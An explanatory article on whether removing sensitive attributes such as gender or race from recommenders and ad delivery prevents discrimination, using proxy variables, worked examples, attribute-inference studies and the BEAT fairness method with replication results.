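# Removing sensitive attributes from personalisation: whether it prevents discrimination and what it costs in relevance

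## What does it mean to remove a sensitive attribute from personalisation?

Personalisation means using data about a person to choose what they see. Video services, shops and social networks do this with recommender systems, which rank films, products or posts for each user. Advertising platforms do it when they choose which ad to show someone. Some of the data states or indirectly reveals sensitive attributes, which are characteristics such as gender, race, age, religion or health. Unequal treatment based on them is forbidden by law or is something many people object to. One common safeguard is to withhold these attributes from the system, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, or blinding. Removing an attribute can mean different things in practice, depending on where in the system it is removed.

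### From a user's history to a ranking

A recommender works from a record of what the user has watched, bought, liked or skipped. It may also use profile details, such as the age and language the user gave at sign-up. A statistical model uses this data to estimate how likely the user is to click on each candidate item or watch it to the end, and the system shows the items in descending order of that estimate. The signals Netflix lists include the languages a member prefers, the devices they use and how long they watched a title. The social network X relies even more heavily on behaviour. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X's engineers have removed every hand-engineered feature (an input that a programmer defined in advance) and rank posts by engagement predicted from a user's past likes, replies and shares.

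Many of these models compress the user's history into a user embedding, which is a list of numbers. Each item gets a list of the same length, and a common way to score a match is to multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A user with the embedding (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.74 with a film at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 with a film at (0.1, 0.9), so the first film ranks higher. Training adjusts the numbers until the scores fit the recorded behaviour, without anyone assigning them a meaning. One of the numbers may come to track gender because men and women on average watch different things.

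### The two stages of an ad

In advertising, both the advertiser and the platform influence who sees an ad. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) divides the process into ad creation and ad delivery. During creation, the advertiser supplies the text and image, sets a budget and specifies which users are eligible to see the ad (targeting). During delivery, the platform chooses which of those users see it. Each time an ad slot opens on a user's screen, the platform runs an auction among all the ads whose audience includes that user.

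The highest bid does not necessarily win. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the company's own account of its system, gives the rule, which in simple form is:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants, such as a click. The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely this person is to take that action, and the quality score reflects factors such as how often people hide the ad.

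Suppose a job ad bids $5 per click and a shoe ad bids $2, both with a quality score of 0.02. For a user with a 4 per cent chance of clicking on the job ad and a 5 per cent chance of clicking on the shoe ad, the job ad scores 5 × 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.22 and beats the shoe ad's 0.12. For a user with only a 1 per cent chance of clicking on the job ad, its score falls to 0.07 and the shoe ad wins, even though the employer set the same terms for both users.

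The employer would not normally find out, either. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that advertisers generally give Meta a budget and let it bid for them, and that Meta does not report individual bids or what each user cost.

### Four places to take the attribute out

The most visible place to remove a sensitive attribute is the advertiser's targeting menu. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a developer page updated in May 2026, lists the limits for housing, employment and financial ads in the United States, Canada and Europe. Advertisers cannot select a gender or ZIP codes, and any location they choose must include a radius of at least 15 miles (15 kilometres in Europe). The age range is set at 18 to 65 and over, except for credit ads in Europe. Advertisers also cannot use lookalike audiences, which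 the platform assembles from people who resemble their existing customers. For all ads, Meta has withdrawn targeting options that refer to health, race or ethnicity, political affiliation, religion or sexual orientation. These rules restrict advertisers but do not cover how the platform then delivers the ads.

Delivery changes only when someone edits the inputs to the models that predict clicks. Netflix, for example, says its recommendations do not take age or gender into account. Meta describes a similar effort for housing, employment and credit ads in the United States and Canada. Its engineers look for features that draw on what users reported about themselves, features whose names suggest a protected characteristic, and interest segments that a 2019 legal settlement had already removed from targeting. The list of protected characteristics is long and includes breastfeeding, smoking and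 firearm ownership. But because the engineers search by a feature's origin and name, they could miss one that has an innocuous name and correlates strongly with race.

Editing the inputs does not remove the attribute from the user embedding, which the model learns from behaviour. Meta says that the user summaries in one of its systems do not take age, gender or estimated race as inputs but are still "likely to have some correlation" with those attributes. To remove the attribute at this level, developers have to change what the model learns. *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* (Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, 2022) describes one such method, the fair representation, which is a new set of variables from which a model can rebuild the original data with few errors but can hardly recover the attribute. A cruder method, suppression, drops every input whose correlation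 with the attribute exceeds some threshold, and may lose much legitimate information. Neither Netflix's policy nor Meta's search for features works at the level of the embedding.

Finally, a company can decline to collect or infer the attribute at all. Platforms commonly ask for age and gender at sign-up but seldom for race. Meta, on the advice of outside privacy and civil rights experts, chose not to collect, hold or infer race for identifiable individuals. In theory, this is the most thorough form of removal, but comparing outcomes across groups requires some knowledge of who belongs to which. Meta reports that lacking this data initially made it hard to assess whether its products replicated societal bias. It now estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes in aggregate, adding statistical noise to protect individuals.

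### Four meanings of fairness, and one job ad

A system satisfies fairness through unawareness if it decides whether to show a user an item without using the sensitive attribute as an input, though it may use anything else it holds about that user. If the attribute is gender, an auditor with access to the model can test this by flipping every user's recorded gender and counting how many decisions change. The test is difficult without access because, as Castelnovo and colleagues point out, unawareness is a requirement on how the model works and places few limits on its output.

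The other definitions concern results. Demographic parity holds when each group receives the item at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equal quality of service means that the system works as well for one group as for another. For a film recommender, that could mean equal ranking accuracy for men and women. For a job ad, the natural version is equality of opportunity, which means that the ad is seen by the same share of each group's members who are a good match for the job.

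A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if she would have received the same decision had her sensitive attribute been different. This requires more than changing the gender field in a database, because being a different gender would have changed other things about her as well. Castelnovo and colleagues give the example of admissions to Berkeley in 1973, where women tended to apply to the more demanding departments. Had a male applicant been a woman, he would have applied to different departments too.

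Suppose an invented ad for a delivery driver job has 1,000 women and 1,000 men in its audience. The advertiser has not targeted by gender, and the model that chooses who sees the ad has no gender input. The model does use browsing history, and people who read about cars have clicked on driving jobs more often. The ad reaches 100 women and 300 men.

The system satisfies unawareness because it has no gender field. It fails demographic parity because it shows the ad to 10 per cent of eligible women and 30 per cent of eligible men. Women make up half of those eligible but a quarter of those reached, a skew of 25 percentage points. Suppose 200 people in each group would have applied had they seen the ad, and it reached 40 of those women and 120 of those men. Service is then unequal as well, at 20 per cent for women and 60 per cent for men. If a woman who did not see the ad would have read more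 about cars had she been a man, and would therefore have seen it, the system is not counterfactually fair to her.

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) describes a test of two ads for drivers in North Carolina, one for Domino's and one for Instacart. The jobs had similar requirements, but the companies' existing workforces differed in their share of men. On Facebook, the Domino's ad went to a higher fraction of men than the Instacart ad did. On LinkedIn, there was no gender skew between the two. The Facebook result is evidence against relying on neutral targeting to prevent skewed delivery. However, the test does not establish which inputs Facebook's delivery models used, so it is unclear how much removing gender from those inputs would have helped.

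A platform generally cannot promise both unawareness and parity. Castelnovo and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends based on a credit rating. If women have higher ratings on average, a single cut-off gives them loans at a higher rate than men. Equalising the rates requires either a different cut-off for each gender, which uses the attribute, or ignoring the rating, which discards information about who repays.

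Parity is also a debatable aim. Meta asks how evenly a platform should spread information about a job in which one group has substantially less interest. Equality of opportunity takes account of such differences, but it needs a trustworthy record of who was a good match, and that record may reflect past discrimination. The same policy can also fit either aim, depending on how one interprets the targeting. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt by engineers at Meta to make the people who see an ad resemble its eligible audience. The engineers write that this amounts to equal opportunity if being in the audience counts as being qualified, and to demographic parity if targeting is only a rough guess at who might be interested.

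### Measuring relevance

To find out how much removal reduces relevance, researchers need to measure how well the items shown match what the user wants or acts on. For recommenders, they usually hide the last item in each user's history, have the system rank a set of candidates, and check how high the hidden item ranks. The hit rate at 10 is the share of users for whom it appears in the top ten.

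NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, also takes account of position. Each relevant item earns a credit of 1 divided by log₂(rank + 1), and the total is then divided by the best total possible. With one hidden film:

- film in first place: 1 / log₂(2) = 1.00
- film in third place: 1 / log₂(4) = 0.50

Both lists count equally as a hit. Both measures also use past behaviour as the correct answer, so if earlier recommendations rarely showed driving jobs to women, a model that repeats that pattern can score well.

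In advertising, the click rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions, which are the times the ad is shown. Reach is the number of distinct people, or strictly accounts, shown the ad, and the cost per person reached is the money spent divided by the reach. If an advertiser spends $20 on an ad that reaches 800 people, the cost is 2.5 cents per person, or $25 per thousand, the unit Imana and colleagues use. They also show why the difference between impressions and reach matters for fairness. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, its impressions are perfectly balanced by gender.

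### Why organisations do it

Legal risk is the most obvious motive. In a June 2022 complaint, the US government alleged that Meta's algorithms for choosing who receives housing ads relied in part on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, according to the Department of Justice's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*. A company that has removed those characteristics can at least answer that allegation, though the law may require more. It can also document the removal, and the Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)* lists a clear audit trail among the technique's uses.

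Privacy and user trust are also reasons to remove a sensitive attribute. A company cannot leak or misuse data it does not hold. Meta's *Personal attributes*, a rule about the wording of ads, bars advertisers from implying that they know a reader's religion, health or sexual orientation, because people could find such ads "intrusive, unsettling or inaccurate". The rule does not cover targeting, but a feed that visibly sorted people by faith or illness would cause the same unease.

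The best argument for removal is that it stops deliberate exclusion. Ali and colleagues recount that in 2016 ProPublica reporters managed to run housing ads on Facebook that explicitly excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities", which advertisers could select from a menu. Removing that option ends this form of discrimination immediately, without requiring anyone to define fairness first. Ali and colleagues add that a determined advertiser could achieve the same result in other ways, so the protection is strongest against casual or careless discriminators.

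There is also evidence for blinding outside advertising. In *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023) point to orchestras that hired more women once candidates auditioned behind a screen. They also cite a text-processing model that became fairer, with no loss of overall performance, when its developers masked names and pronouns during training. The orchestra comparison makes blinding look more effective than it may be in personalisation, because a screen hides nearly everything about a musician except the playing, whereas a recommender without a gender field still has the whole browsing history. Hertwig and colleagues therefore want proof from the setting where a blinded algorithm will operate before anyone calls it unbiased.

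Removal may also do little harm to relevance. Morris (2016), in *Netflix says Geography, Age, and Gender Are 'Garbage' for Predicting Taste*, reported that Netflix treated demographic data as almost irrelevant to its predictions, and a company in that position loses little accuracy by leaving it out. Meta is less sure about ads, and acknowledges that including gender might make a model more accurate and improve the user's experience. Meta also notes that an employer that wants to reach women because few of them apply can no longer select them, since the restriction applies whatever the advertiser's motive.

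## How can a system discriminate on an attribute it never sees?

A company that deletes the gender field still has other data about each user, much of which differs on average between men and women. A model that predicts clicks can therefore treat men and women differently without a record of their gender. It uses proxy variables, which are permitted inputs, or combinations of inputs, that correlate with the sensitive attribute and can substitute for it. Sometimes one input is enough, such as a postcode in a segregated city. Online platforms more often have hundreds of inputs that each correlate weakly with the attribute but together identify it almost as well as the deleted field did. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding, because the remaining inputs repeat information that was in the deleted field.

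### From redlining to redundant encoding

The idea comes from research on redlining, in which lenders refuse credit to people from certain neighbourhoods where most residents belong to a minority. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, gave the problem a precise form. They showed that taking all the discriminatory attributes out of a dataset does not guarantee fair decisions if other knowledge links the remaining attributes to a group. In a longer version of the work, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini illustrate this with figures for New York:

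- Across the city, 25 per cent of people receive a bad credit rating.
- In neighbourhood 10451, 95 per cent do.
- According to census data, 80 per cent of the people in that neighbourhood are black.

The credit records do not include race, but these figures let us calculate the minimum share of black residents with a bad rating. Of every 100 people in the neighbourhood, 80 are black and 95 have a bad rating. Even if the five without one are all black, 75 of the 80 black residents have a bad rating, which is 94 per cent, or about 3.7 times the city average. By the same arithmetic, at least 15 of the 20 other residents have one too. The rule harms nearly everyone in the neighbourhood, and most of them are black. The lender can apply the rule without consulting the census, which an analyst would need to detect this pattern.

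*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) applies the idea to online advertising. It lists redundant encoding among discriminatory practices and uses it to argue against what it calls fairness through blindness. When a system bases its decisions on a long online history, a person's group membership may be spread across that history without anyone recognising it. The paper's example is a tracking network that used browsing, location and shopping to sort people into 66 groups, which the bank Capital One then used to decide which credit card to show each visitor. One group, "White Picket Fences", covered people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000. The description does not mention race, but Dwork and colleagues were concerned that such sorting could steer minority customers towards worse credit offers.

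In the New York example, someone could read the rule and object to it. A model trained on clicks has no such rule and never needs to predict anyone's gender. If men have clicked on an ad more often, users with any characteristic that is more common among men will also have clicked more often, and training raises the weight the model gives that characteristic.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible to see an ad, and the advertiser can afford to show it to 1,000 of them. Men click on it 4 per cent of the time and women 2 per cent. A platform that uses gender to maximise clicks shows the ad to all the men, for an expected 40 clicks, while one that picks people at random reaches about 500 men and 500 women, for an expected 20 + 10 = 30.

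Now suppose the platform deletes gender but keeps one proxy, which 80 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men have. The 800 women and 200 men with the proxy click 2.4 per cent of the time on average, while the 800 men and 200 women without it click 3.6 per cent of the time. Because people without the proxy click more, a blind model trained on past clicks shows the ad to them. That audience is 80 per cent men and produces 36 clicks.

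With more proxies, the model gets closer to the result it would have had with gender. Suppose there are three, each present for 80 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men, and independent within each gender. (In other words, knowing that a woman has one of them says nothing about whether she has the others.) The users then divide as follows:

| Proxies present | Men | Women | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
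| 0 | 512 | 8 | 3.97% |
| 1 | 384 | 96 | 3.60% |
| 2 | 96 | 384 | 2.40% |
| 3 | 8 | 512 | 2.03% |

The first two rows contain exactly 1,000 people, of whom 896 are men. Showing the ad to them produces 896 × 0.04 + 104 × 0.02 = 37.9 clicks. With five proxies, choosing everyone who has two or fewer gives 942 men and 58 women.

| What the platform uses | Men in the audience | Skew towards men | Expected clicks |
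|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 50% | 0 points | 30 |
| One proxy | 80% | 30 points | 36 |
| Three proxies | 89.6% | 39.6 points | 37.9 |
| Five proxies | 94.2% | 44.2 points | 38.8 |
| Gender itself | 100% | 50 points | 40 |

Each time a man takes a woman's place in the audience, the expected number of clicks rises by 0.02. Clicks and skew therefore rise together:

expected clicks = 30 + 0.2 × skew in percentage points

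With one proxy, the platform keeps 60 per cent of both the skew and the extra clicks that gender would have given it. With five, it keeps 88 per cent of both. Because the remaining skew and the retained relevance come from the same information, deleting gender in this example loses few clicks when it also removes little skew. With five proxies, the platform loses 1.2 clicks out of 40, and the skew falls by less than 6 of its 50 points.

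When a company reports that dropping an attribute hardly affected its system's accuracy, the attribute may be irrelevant to what people want, which is how Netflix has described demographic data. But the result would look the same if the attribute was highly relevant and the rest of the data already contained the same information.

The example assumes that relevance differs only by gender. All men have the same chance of clicking, and all women share a different chance, so a proxy is useful only as evidence of gender. Real people vary much more. A woman who reads about cars may be more likely to want a driving job than a man who does not, and an input that identifies her improves relevance without adding to the skew, so the two no longer rise together. The example also assumes that the proxies are independent, which overstates how much they reveal about gender, because real inputs overlap.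 Someone who likes one musical probably likes others, so the fifth musical adds less information than the first. However, a real platform has far more than five inputs.

### How much ordinary behaviour reveals

Researchers have measured how well a classifier can infer attributes from the kinds of data that recommenders hold. *BlurMe* (Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis, 2012) inferred gender from film ratings alone, using a model trained on a relatively small number of users who had disclosed their gender. A later reproduction, *BlurM(or)e* (Strucks, Slokom and Larson, 2019), reports that the original classifier was correct for 80.2 per cent of users in MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of a million ratings of about 3,700 films by 6,040 people. The reproduced classifier was correct for about 76 or 81 per cent, depending on how the ratings were scaled.

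Those figures are less impressive than they look, because 4,331 of the 6,040 users are men and a program that always guessed "male" would be right 72 per cent of the time. A fairer measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen man a higher score for being male than it gives a randomly chosen woman. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The original classifier scored 0.85 and the reproduction 0.81. Another classifier used only which films each person had rated, not the ratings themselves. It scored 0.81 in the original and 0.77 in the reproduction, so a recommender that records only what people watch would probably hold much of the same information.

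Facebook data gave stronger results. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied 58,466 volunteers in the United States who had used a personality-test app. The volunteers had an average of 170 Likes each, public endorsements of pages such as bands, brands and films. The researchers condensed these Likes into 100 numbers per person, much as a recommender builds a user embedding, and fitted a simple statistical model to those numbers.

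| Distinction | Users with a label | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| African American or white | 7,000 (all ethnic groups) | 0.95 |
| Male or female | 57,505 | 0.93 |
| Democrat or Republican | 9,752 | 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | 18,833 | 0.82 |
| Parents together or separated before the user was 21 | 766 | 0.60 |

For sexual orientation, the AUC was 0.88 among men and 0.75 among women. People often misquote these figures as the share of users classified correctly. The researchers labelled only 4.3 per cent of the men gay, based on their profiles, so a classifier with an AUC of 0.88 could still be wrong about most of the men it identified as gay. The volunteers were young, averaging about 26, and had chosen to take personality tests, so the results may not carry over exactly to other users.

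However, an ad system can produce a large skew even when it cannot infer anyone's sensitive attributes with near certainty. The single proxy in the worked example identifies gender correctly for only 80 per cent of users, yet the audience it selects is 80 per cent men.

More recent work extends these findings to other records. *From Beats to Breaches* (Cecconello, Conti and colleagues, 2026) inferred age, gender, country, drinking, smoking and personality from public music playlists. Its tool outperformed earlier methods in nine of 15 tasks. Adding dummy playlists to a user's account lowered the tool's F1-score (which combines the share of its guesses that are right with the share of cases it finds) by an average of 10 points. The survey *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes a study that inferred age, gender, race, education and income from the browsing histories of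 250,000 users.

The recommendations a user receives also reveal something about their attributes. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, tried to infer attributes from the list of items recommended to a user, and report accuracies of 76.4 and 64.8 per cent. As with the film ratings, these figures are hard to judge without knowing how accurate it would be to always guess the most common answer.

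In all these studies, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the attribute, using people whose attribute they knew. This shows that the data contain the information, but a recommender trained for another purpose might make little use of it. *Stereotype-aware collaborative filtering*, by Frisch, Leger and Grandvalet, offers more direct evidence. They fitted several recommenders to the MovieLens ratings without using gender, and two of these sorted users by taste into 15 groups. Women make up 27 per cent of the users, so if the grouping had nothing to do with gender, each group would be roughly 27 per cent women.

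Frisch and colleagues compared the actual groups with that expectation using a chi-square statistic, which would average 14 if gender and grouping were unrelated. It was 44 for one recommender and 187 for the other. Chance alone would produce a value of at least 44 about once in 20,000 tries. The test shows that the groups depend on gender but does not measure how strongly. The output also differed by gender, with the system ranking one film above another for a different share of men than of women.

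### Why deleting the proxies is hard

Deleting all five proxies as well would remove the skew in the worked example, because the platform could then only choose at random. Deleting four of them lowers the share of men from 94.2 to 80 per cent and reduces clicks by 2.8. Deleting the last one lowers the share to 50 per cent and reduces clicks by another six. A company that found and removed most of its proxies could therefore still have most of its skew.

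A company would struggle to list all the proxies for a sensitive attribute. Kosinski and colleagues found that fewer than 5 per cent of the users labelled gay had Liked an explicitly gay page, such as "Being Gay" or "Gay Marriage". The predictions relied instead on popular pages that were each only moderately informative, such as those for Britney Spears and Desperate Housewives. A search by name, like the one Meta conducts on its ad features, would find the explicitly gay pages but miss the popular ones. In the MovieLens data, Strucks and colleagues found that a large number of films indicate gender, so there is no short list to delete.

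Some inputs act as a proxy for a sensitive attribute only in combination. *Fairness without the sensitive attribute via Causal Variational Autoencoder* (Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, 2021) gives the example of car insurance, where the colour and model of a car together with the driver's occupation can bring gender bias into the price. As an extreme case, suppose women drive either small red cars or large grey ones, men drive either large red cars or small grey ones, and all four kinds are equally common. Half of each gender then drives a red car and half drives a small one, so checking colour and size separately would find no correlation with gender, even though together they identify it perfectly.

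Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing fairness under unawareness through counterfactual reasoning*, note that most methods for finding proxies look for linear relationships, and they propose a test that can detect more complicated ones. They train a second classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from the same inputs as the decision model. If the decision model rejects a woman for a loan, a program changes her other details, such as income or the length of the loan, until the model approves her. If the second classifier now classifies her as a man, the changes that won approval also made her look male, which suggests that the decision model relies on proxies for gender. The test can reveal a problem without anyone listing the proxies in advance. However, training the second classifier requires data on people whose attribute is known, and a company that has declined to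 collect race does not have this for race.

Individual users may have an easier task, because they only need to hide their own data. Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2015), in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, tested this with data on 164,883 Facebook users in the United States. For each trait, they assumed that an advertiser would target the 10 per cent of users with the highest scores, and counted how many Likes a targeted user would have to hide to drop out of that group. The average was fewer than ten, or about 2 to 3 per cent of the user's Likes.

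That result depended on the model. When Chen and colleagues switched to naive Bayes, a simple method that treats every Like as separate evidence even when several overlap, users had to hide an average of 57 of their Likes, or about 15 per cent. To escape the classification "female", they had to hide more than 377. For most traits, the switch reduced predictive performance by only about 5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the company does not retrain its model after people hide Likes. If a company deletes an input for everyone and retrains, the model can shift weight to other inputs that correlate with it.

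Adding misleading data has a similar weakness. Weinsberg and colleagues gave each user extra ratings for films typical of the opposite gender. With 10 per cent more ratings, the accuracy of their gender classifier fell from 80.2 to 2.5 per cent. But as Strucks and colleagues point out, anyone who knew about the change could reverse the classifier's answers and be right 97.5 per cent of the time. The added ratings were also easy to spot, because some obscure films had about ten times as many ratings as before.

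A company with a complete list of proxies would still have good reasons to keep many of them. Frisch and colleagues list the films whose ratings differ most by gender. Women rated *Dirty Dancing* and *The Sound of Music* relatively highly, while men favoured *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* and *Animal House*. A recommender that ignored all such films would have less information about users' gender, but it would also lose the information about who likes musicals. A man who loves musicals would get worse recommendations, even though his taste is the opposite of the stereotype.

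Changing the worked example shows how hard it can be to separate the two roles of a proxy. Suppose the single proxy now measures interest in the ad directly, so that people without the proxy click 4 per cent of the time and people with it 2 per cent, whatever their gender. A blind model selects the same 800 men and 200 women as before, and the skew is again 30 points. The audience now produces 40 clicks instead of 36, and giving the model gender too would not add any. Deleting the proxy would balance the audience in both versions, but it would lose six clicks in the original and ten in this one.

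To find out which version was true, an auditor would have to compare men and women who have the same value of the proxy, because counting the men and women who saw the ad would not distinguish the two. In the original version, men click twice as often as women with the same proxy value, and in the new version they click equally often. Most real inputs probably fall in between. For example, reading about cars is more common among men, but it also distinguishes women who might want a driving job from those who would not.

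## When does removal reduce bias, and when does it make bias worse?

In the worked example with proxies, deleting gender always lowered the skew, if only slightly, but with real data, removal can eliminate nearly all of the skew, leave most of it in place, or increase it. Ascarza and Israeli (2022) warn in *Eliminating Unintended Bias in Personalized Policies Using Bias-Eliminating Adapted Trees (BEAT)* that removal does not solve the problem and in some cases increases the bias. They tested their own alternative with simulations and an online experiment.

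### Choosing who gets a coupon

Suppose a company wants to send a discount coupon to half of its customers. A coupon is wasted on someone who would have bought anyway, so the company needs to know whose behaviour the coupon would change. It first runs a trial that gives the coupon to a random selection of customers. It then trains a model on the results to estimate how much the coupon raises each customer's chance of buying, and targets the half with the highest estimates.

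Ascarza and Israeli's model is a causal forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree repeatedly divides the people in the trial into two groups, each time using the division (by age or favourite brand, for example) that makes the two groups' responses to the coupon differ most.

The paper evaluates the resulting policy on two measures. Efficiency is the share of people who choose the discounted product when the company targets half of them. Imbalance is how much the targeted and untargeted halves differ in their protected attributes. It is calculated by putting each attribute on a common scale, squaring the difference between the two halves' averages, and adding up the results. If both halves have the same mix of ages, races and genders, the imbalance is zero.

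### Why the same step has opposite effects

An invented example shows how removal can lower the skew in one case and raise it in another. A shop has 2,000 male and 2,000 female customers and can send 2,000 coupons. A coupon raises the chance of a purchase by 6 percentage points for frequent shoppers, 4 for occasional shoppers and 2 for rare ones. The men shop more often:

| | Frequent | Occasional | Rare |
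|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Women | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Suppose also that a coupon's effect is one percentage point larger for men at every level of shopping. A model that has both gender and shopping frequency targets all the frequent shoppers and then the occasional male shoppers, for a total of 1,600 men and 400 women. Without gender, the model cannot distinguish men from women among the occasional shoppers, so it picks half of them at random and targets 1,300 men and 700 women in total. Removing gender therefore halves the skew from 30 points to 15. The remaining skew exists because frequent shoppers are mostly men.

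If men and women shop equally often (700 frequent, 600 occasional and 700 rare shoppers of each gender), with the rest of the example unchanged, shopping frequency is no longer related to gender, and removing gender eliminates the skew. If men shop more often, as before, but the extra percentage point belongs to women, the model with gender produces an exactly balanced audience by targeting the frequent shoppers and then the occasional female shoppers. In this case, removing gender introduces a skew.

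| Who shops more | Who responds more at the same frequency | Men in the audience, with gender | Men in the audience, without gender | Extra sales, with and without gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Men | 80% | 65% | 124, 121 |
| Neither | Men | 65% | 50% | 121, 118 |
| Men | Women | 50% | 65% | 118, 115 |

Removing gender loses the shop three sales in every row. The blind model produces the same audience in the first and third rows because it can use only shopping frequency. Removal affects these rows differently because gender had added to the men's advantage in the first and cancelled it out in the third.

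If the shop held other inputs that revealed gender, as in the earlier example with proxies, removing gender would lose it fewer sales, but gender would still have some effect on the audience.

### The gift-card experiment

In their experiment, Ascarza and Israeli offered 3,146 online participants a choice between gift cards for two restaurant chains, Panera Bread and Domino's Pizza. Half chose between two $5 cards. For the other half, the Domino's card was worth $10, to imitate a $5 coupon. The data also included age, race and gender, as well as 190 permitted variables such as brand preferences, exercise and coupon use.

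Haanappel (2022), in *Achieving fair personalization policies in marketing*, a bachelor's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, repeated the analysis on the same data. The first three rows below give the results, and the last two are benchmarks that Haanappel took from the original paper's appendix:

| Policy | Efficiency | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Causal forest with protected attributes | 0.578 | 0.155 |
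| Causal forest without them | 0.576 | 0.056 |
| Ascarza and Israeli's method (medium setting) | 0.574 | 0.042 |
| Half of the people, chosen at random | 0.564 | 0.039 |
| Discount for everyone | 0.661 | 0.000 |

Removing the protected attributes cut the imbalance from 0.155 to 0.056, with almost no change in efficiency. Ascarza and Israeli's method lowered it slightly more, to 0.042, but Haanappel concluded that the method was not significantly better than removal. Removal alone therefore achieved most of the reduction, which is hard to reconcile with Ascarza and Israeli's warning that it "often exacerbates the problem by making it undetectable".

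Removal looks better when compared with the random policy, which still had an imbalance of 0.039. That imbalance probably arose because each test involved only 315 people, and two random halves of a group that size will differ a little by chance. If 0.039 is the lowest score a policy can be expected to achieve, removal eliminated about 85 per cent of the avoidable imbalance.

However, there was little efficiency to lose. Personalisation with every variable raised Domino's share by only 1.4 percentage points over random targeting, and the scores varied by about five points from one random split of the data to another. The experiment is good evidence that removal can reduce imbalance, but weak evidence that it does so with little loss of efficiency where personalisation brings large gains.

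Removing age probably worked well because the full model had relied directly on it. When Haanappel shifted each person's age by one standard deviation, the full model changed its decision for 16.7 per cent of people. The other 190 variables were evidently too weak as proxies for age to restore that pattern.

### Penalising unbalanced splits

Ascarza and Israeli's own method, BEAT, changes how the trees divide people. An ordinary causal forest picks the split that makes the response differ most. BEAT subtracts a penalty if the split also separates people by protected attribute:

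score of a split = difference in response − γ × difference in protected attributes

The company chooses γ (gamma), which sets how much balance matters. Suppose that splitting people by favourite brand scores 10 for difference in response and 4 for difference in protected attributes, while splitting them by exercise scores 7 and 1. With γ at 0, the tree splits by brand. With γ at 2, brand scores 10 − 8 = 2 and exercise scores 7 − 2 = 5, so the tree splits by exercise. The groups are then more balanced, but the company learns less about who responds.

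When γ is 0, BEAT has no penalty and is an ordinary forest without the protected attributes. Removal is therefore one end of BEAT's trade-off curve, and raising γ moves a policy along it. The curve is barely visible in the gift-card data because there was so little efficiency to lose. It is clearer in Haanappel's second test, which used a Portuguese bank's records of phone calls to 4,119 clients about a savings product, with age and marital status as the protected attributes.

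| Method | Efficiency | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.778 | 0.052 |
| Protected attributes removed (γ = 0) | 0.778 | 0.015 |
| BEAT, γ = 3 | 0.748 | 0.007 |
| BEAT, γ = 5 | 0.727 | 0.006 |
| BEAT, γ = 8 | 0.728 | 0.005 |

Removing the sensitive attributes again achieved most of the reduction in bias, this time without lowering efficiency. BEAT halved the remaining bias but lowered efficiency by three percentage points. Stricter settings lowered it by five and barely reduced bias further. The bank had not run a randomised trial, so these models ranked clients by how likely they were to buy, not by how much a call would persuade them.

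BEAT has to calculate the difference in protected attributes for every possible split, so the company needs those attributes for everyone in its training data, but not for the customers it later targets.

Another method in the comparison kept the forest unchanged but subtracted from each input the value that a person's protected attributes would predict. In Haanappel's replication, this raised the imbalance from 0.155 to 0.242, probably because the subtraction encoded the attributes in the inputs. Participants rated brands on a three-point scale, so if the method subtracts 0.17 from the ratings of 30-year-olds and 0.21 from those of 50-year-olds, the decimals reveal their ages.

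Adjusting inputs can reduce bias, though. Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, made the inputs to a decision rule independent of sensitive attributes, then used the rule to assign unemployed people in Swiss records to training programmes. The assignments became substantially fairer, and people's average chances of finding work fell only slightly.

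### When the same input means different things

Removal can also make bias worse when a model needs the attribute to interpret its other inputs. *Ignorance isn't bliss*, an article by Reid and O'Callaghan for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, illustrates this with artificial data on job applicants. In the example, a company has hired about 20 per cent of past applicants, and a model uses gender and years of experience to predict who would be hired. Women in the data have less experience on average than equally suitable men.

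| | With gender | Without gender |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 74% |
| Women among those selected | 27% | 17% |

Women make up about 34 per cent of the applicants, so they were already under-represented among those selected. Removing gender more than doubled the shortfall. The model with gender gave being male a negative weight, so a woman scored higher than a man with the same experience. Without gender, the model scored everyone on experience alone, which led it to pass over suitable women and select less suitable men.

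The accuracy figures are less informative than the selection figures, because a model that rejected every applicant would be correct for about 80 per cent of them. Reid and O'Callaghan built the pattern into the data, so the example shows that removal can harm women but not that it usually does. They say the effect varies and that removal sometimes makes outcomes more equal.

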